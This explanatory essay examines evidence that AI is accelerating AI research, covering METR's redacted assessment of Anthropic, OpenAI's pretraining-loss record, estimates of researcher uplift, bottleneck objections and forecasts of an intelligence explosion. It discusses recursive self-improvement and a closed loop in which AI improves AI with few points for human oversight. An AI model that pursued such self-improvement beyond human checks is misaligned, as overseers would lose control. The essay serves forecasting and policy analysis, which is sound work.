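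Adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. It also makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reach that conclusion.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x, compared with 1.9x in the main estimate. The 1.7x matches the figure behind the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

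One of those factors could explain much more of the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by comparing labs. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

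This explanation fits the timing and the size of the change. It does not rule out AI as the reason progress has *stayed* fast, which is what METR's 80% refers to. Outsiders cannot weigh the two explanations properly because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who trusts METR has good reason to take the estimate seriously, but the public evidence alone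 supports the weaker claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores have probably been rising faster, by an uncertain amount and for reasons that are hard to separate.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later that month, Pachocki (2026) published a second set of data, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each actual next piece of text.

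*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the record, which covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

One plausible explanation for the trend involves little help from AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that it had not yet been able to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that any other explanation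 has to be more convincing.

The slow start also makes the ratio of seven look more dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. The figures also may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

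Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. A break in the loss trend need not appear in what finished models can do. On December 5, METR reported that ECI showed no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. OpenAI's data are good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

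### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs to progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of the researchers' speedup.

The first step separates algorithms from computing power, whose growth rates add up to that of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration:

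pace of algorithms = overall pace + (overall pace − 1) × (growth of compute ÷ growth of algorithms)

Suppose that before the acceleration, compute was growing between half as fast as algorithms and equally fast. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace would then require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

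The next step is to separate researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of about 4 to 9x.

The same two steps can be applied to METR's other estimates, on the simplifying assumption that AI caused all of the acceleration.

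| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.6–1.8x | 2.6–3.2x |
| 1.9x | 2.4–2.8x | 5.5–7.8x |
| 2x | 2.5–3x | 6.3–9x |
| 2.8x | 3.7–4.6x | 14–21x |

METR's uncertainty about the overall pace therefore implies a much larger uncertainty about uplift. The uplift required also depends on how labour and compute are weighted. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a fourfold uplift if they are weighted equally, but it would take an eightfold uplift if labour had half the weight of compute, and 2.8x if it had twice the weight.

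Cotra then adjusts for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when research goes faster. Hiring used to offset them, but Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI must provide a growing uplift to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of this, the uplift may now need to be about 10x, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. A 10x uplift would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day. This would help far more than adding nine colleagues per researcher, because they would have to coordinate with one another. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

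### What staff say about their own uplift

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10x. Reported uplift has risen quickly, from a median of 2x among heavy users in November 2025 to 4x among staff in April 2026.

Researchers outside the company doubted the earlier numbers. In a thread that *wunan's Shortform* quotes, Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected that the 2025 figures were inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that 4x should mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. An engineer who reports 4x may only mean that some coding tasks now take a quarter of the time.

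METR has experimental evidence that people misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a randomised trial summarised in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools in one setting, so it is weak evidence of how useful current agents are, but it shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. METR (2026) drew on this work when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It also criticised the company's survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

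METR's later assessment makes the survey figures somewhat easier to believe. Cotra's conversion, run in reverse and without the adjustment for diminishing returns, turns a 4x uplift into an overall pace of about 1.5 to 1.7x. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is well above the 1.15 to 1.3x speedup in progress that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected from AI in 2026. But the surveys could be right by accident, because the conversion has enough free assumptions to fit a wide range of answers, and staff may mean something different by "12x" than Cotra means by "10x".

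### A milestone defined by pace

Anthropic has published data on the level of automation in its own research. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend in a chart that Mowshowitz reproduces. If the trend continued, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that later levels are no harder to reach than earlier ones.

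The company's safety policy, by contrast, contains a milestone that does not depend on which tasks AI can do. Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
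- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Such a threshold avoids arguments about whether a system counts as a coder, an intern or a researcher, and it targets the effect that makes automating AI research worth forecasting. But it requires a reliable baseline and a judgement about what caused the change in pace, and METR's public evidence leaves these two things most uncertain. A lab that waits to observe the doubling, instead of acting when it expects one, will also need months of data after the pace has changed.

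Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research is so close to a factor of two that a small error could put the true figure on the other side. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

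In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

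## Objections to the milestone and the replies

If Cotra is right that Anthropic has met its own threshold, AI is already changing how fast AI improves. Critics reply that forecasters infer too much about the future from this. Some doubt that the research is being automated or that the gains can continue. Others think the milestone is a poor guide to the economy or that outsiders can't check it.

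### Automating tasks and automating research

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, responded in September 2026 to Anthropic's chart of how far it had automated its research. He thinks people confuse six things: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion. Any of the first five can happen without the next.

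Narayanan's main evidence is the recent history of software engineering. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point. They still need engineers, they ship only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people doing the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise.

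Good data support the precedent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, or saved batches of changes, rose by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50% and their releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

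Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the most autonomous agents cannot release software themselves, so the economists did not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code in an AI lab.

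For a lab, the equivalent of a release is a better model. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast is therefore evidence about the step to faster progress, which is the part of Narayanan's chain that the software precedent makes doubtful. He wrote before METR published the estimate. A doubling is much less than the uplift of about 12x that staff report, so much of the gain doesn't translate into faster model improvement, but it is also much more than 30%.

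The estimate also suggests that the steps in the chain need not happen in order. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If AI is nonetheless behind most of the acceleration, progress sped up before the process was automated.

METR's work is a weaker answer to another of Narayanan's arguments, which he calls the "production-progress paradox". He argues that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. People optimise for productivity because it is easy to see, whereas progress becomes clear only in retrospect. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models will tend to have similar ideas. A benchmark score can't rule this out. Labs aim at benchmarks,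 Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR is unsure how its result relates to broader real-world ability.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also offers some direct evidence about open-ended research. It describes an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents could do the engineering, but they responded badly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. Narayanan says his own group found similar limits, but he puts no weight on them because they might soon disappear.

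The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks they will. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Patel argues AI research resembles mathematics. Where answers are checkable and AI can practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Salvaggio accepts that this kind of training explains the gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that it will produce the other abilities research needs. The two are partly talking about different work, since a change to a training method is much easier to check than a choice of research direction. Even Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

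### Bottlenecks and the strength of the loop

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he objects that the feedback loop is too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. According to Smith's summary, Naam argues that AI can automate only short chunks of research, that returns diminish, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money, and that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

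The last of these arguments looks weaker than it did in September, because METR and OpenAI both published evidence of acceleration in November. The other arguments don't depend on it. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

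The simplest bottleneck is work that AI can't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous but can't speed up the other 10. The project now takes 10 days, which is ten times as fast, and no improvement to the AI will shorten it further. Amdahl's law describes this limit. If AI made the 90 days of work only ten times as fast, the project would take 19 days, a speedup of about 5.3x.

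If 10% of the work can't be automated, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at tenfold, which would still allow ten years of research in one year. The cap also holds only while that same 10% can't be automated, and Davidson originally argued that AI able to do 90% of the work would soon help automate the rest. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong objection to the claim that partial automation makes progress almost infinitely fast, but a much weaker one to claims of dangerously fast progress.

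Computing power for experiments is harder to get around, because a lab can automate every researcher and still have to wait for chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If labour and compute have equal weight, and compute stays at its usual level, a standard formula gives

pace of research = [½ × L^(−k) + ½]^(−1/k), with k = 1/elasticity − 1

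where L is the multiple by which labour has grown. At an elasticity of exactly 1 the formula becomes √L, which is what Cotra assumed in estimating researchers' uplift.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26x | 1.26x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit |

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 in software, but it was between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, not between labour and chips. If the elasticity between labour and compute in AI research were also 0.25, unlimited AI labour would speed up that research by about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with algorithms improving two to three times as fast, as Cotra infers from METR's estimate. But an elasticity of 0.8 fits the present evidence about as well as an elasticity of 1, and the two imply completely different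 outcomes once labour is abundant.

Older data don't settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024 figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Labour substitutes well for compute in one version of the model, but not in the version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

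### Davidson's three stages

Davidson reached a similar view after reading METR's report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the report says about each:

- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in benchmark scores produced a large increase in useful research labour, so this stage is much stronger than he used to think.
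- **From labour to research effort.** Extra labour roughly doubled the pace without a matching acceleration in compute. This rules out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen from economists, but bottlenecks could still appear later, which he always thought more plausible.
- **From effort to capability.** Some of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, so he thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had assumed.

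Davidson partly answers people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If the extra labour didn't cause it, he argues, then ordinary research must have been more productive than expected, which also strengthens the loop. This argument is weaker if reinforcement learning was a one-time gain.

He is most uncertain about algorithms that work only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a breakthrough that helps only in big models. A million automated researchers with small experiment budgets might never notice the next such breakthrough. METR could foresee no bottlenecks, which counts against this worry, but Lorica reports that the finding covers only the next year.

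Davidson came to think it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI R&D soon, and moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would then follow. He thinks whether it would follow "could go either way" and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project, even though his 2023 model did much to popularise the feedback loop. In 2025 his organisation published the more optimistic *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argued from the available evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

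Other work also separates a fast loop from a runaway one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. Reaching infinity would require the time for one trip around the loop to fall rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, for example, capability could double in the first three months, quadruple in the next three and grow eightfold in the three after that, and still be finite on every date. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts milder growth, with more repetition and waste as labs put more agents and compute into a problem.

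Forecasters should therefore give two numbers: the probability that AI automates AI research by some date, and the probability that an explosion follows if it does. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might start at 30% and 40% and then, like Davidson, raise the first a lot and the second a little, to 60% and 50%. The probability of both rises from 12% to 30%, so this forecaster now expects the milestone but still thinks an explosion is unlikely.

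The milestone would matter even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast regardless, and he doesn't think society can handle that pace.

### The wrong target for jobs and growth

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the standard story into three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. The third is the one that matters to someone forecasting wages or growth, who could be right about the first two and still be wrong by decades.

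Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic version of this objection in 2025, arguing that most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy, not from automating R&D. In their view, R&D accounts for a fairly modest part of the growth in what workers produce. They also think research jobs require so many different skills that AI able to do those jobs fully could already do much of the economy's other work. If so, forecasters interested in jobs should track job automation directly.

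The argument about value is convincing for research in general, but the reason to watch AI research is that automating it brings forward the AI that does everything else. The argument about skills is more serious, because if research is among the last things AI can fully do, its automation gives no early warning of wider automation. However, work at AI labs is relatively easy to automate because nearly all of it happens on computers, and the labs' experience so far suggests that AI can greatly speed up this work before it can do all of it.

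Forecasts of the two kinds of milestone are very far apart.

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | SAR, and TED-AI (at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| When they answered | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Condition | Nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially | The milestone arrives this century |
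| Forecast | SAR in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | Median expert 2050; median superforecaster 2047 |

The panel's figures come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions.

The difference between research and the rest of the economy explains little of the gap of twenty years or more, because TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project thinks may well arrive before 2028, is about as broad as the panel's milestone. The panel's wording is stricter in one way, because a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date.

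The timing of the surveys probably explains a few years of the difference. The panel answered before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data, and the AI Futures forecasters have moved their own dates earlier since the spring. The conditions also affect the dates, but both make them earlier. Leaving out a deliberate slowdown removes one cause of delay, and assuming arrival this century excludes anyone who would have answered "later" or "never".

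Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between the forecasters themselves. The AI Futures forecasters believe in a strong feedback loop, and people who believe in one are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. The panel's median gives much more weight to people who don't. The panel's members may be too slow to update, given the record that Naam mentions, but a small group that shares a model can also make the same mistake. Someone planning for the labour market shouldn't treat 2027 as a consensus date for any milestone.

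Noah Smith has a different reason for thinking the explosion is the wrong focus. He wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably become strongly superhuman in most or all of them, with or without a runaway loop. On that view, the loop affects when AI becomes strongly superhuman more than whether it does.

### Who can see it, and who gains from announcing it

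All these arguments depend on data that the labs control. Salvaggio points out that METR's report, which had a favourable headline and redacted evidence, came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is improving itself. Similarly, OpenAI set the test for its own research intern and announced that the intern had passed.

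Salvaggio also says Anthropic commissioned METR's report. This is misleading if it means that Anthropic paid for it. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free AI from these companies.

METR also depends on AI companies in ways that aren't financial. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this, but it could not insist on the check.

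Labs can have reasons to understate the speedup as well as to exaggerate it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was below two, although according to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a lab's safety policy attaches consequences to crossing a threshold, the lab has a reason to report a number just below it, even though its investors would like a higher one. Outsiders therefore can't just discount a lab's claims by a fixed amount.

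Independent access helps with this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", an error that readers of the report could not have found on their own. METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the evidence in the report did not establish this, and Anthropic was expected to revise the public version.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. The company presented this as a way to be accountable without releasing information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. But with access alone, outsiders have to trust the evaluator instead of the lab. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible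 of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, whose Anthropic assessment fell well short of this standard because of the redactions.

Mandatory reporting would fix a different problem, which is that each lab now decides whether to admit outsiders, what to let them examine and when to announce anything. A law could require every leading lab to report the same figures on a fixed schedule, such as the benchmark scores of its internal models, its computing power for experiments and the size of its research staff. Labs could give these figures to a regulator in confidence. That would address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's account of the figures.

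Deciding what to report is difficult. Lorica asks what a regulator should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Hours of agent work are easy to count, but they measure use. The pace of progress matters more, but estimating it takes judgement. Narayanan would rather regulate the closed loop, in which AI improves AI with too few points for human oversight, than limit computing power. Although he has doubts about an intelligence explosion, he too thinks governments should watch for the full automation of AI research.
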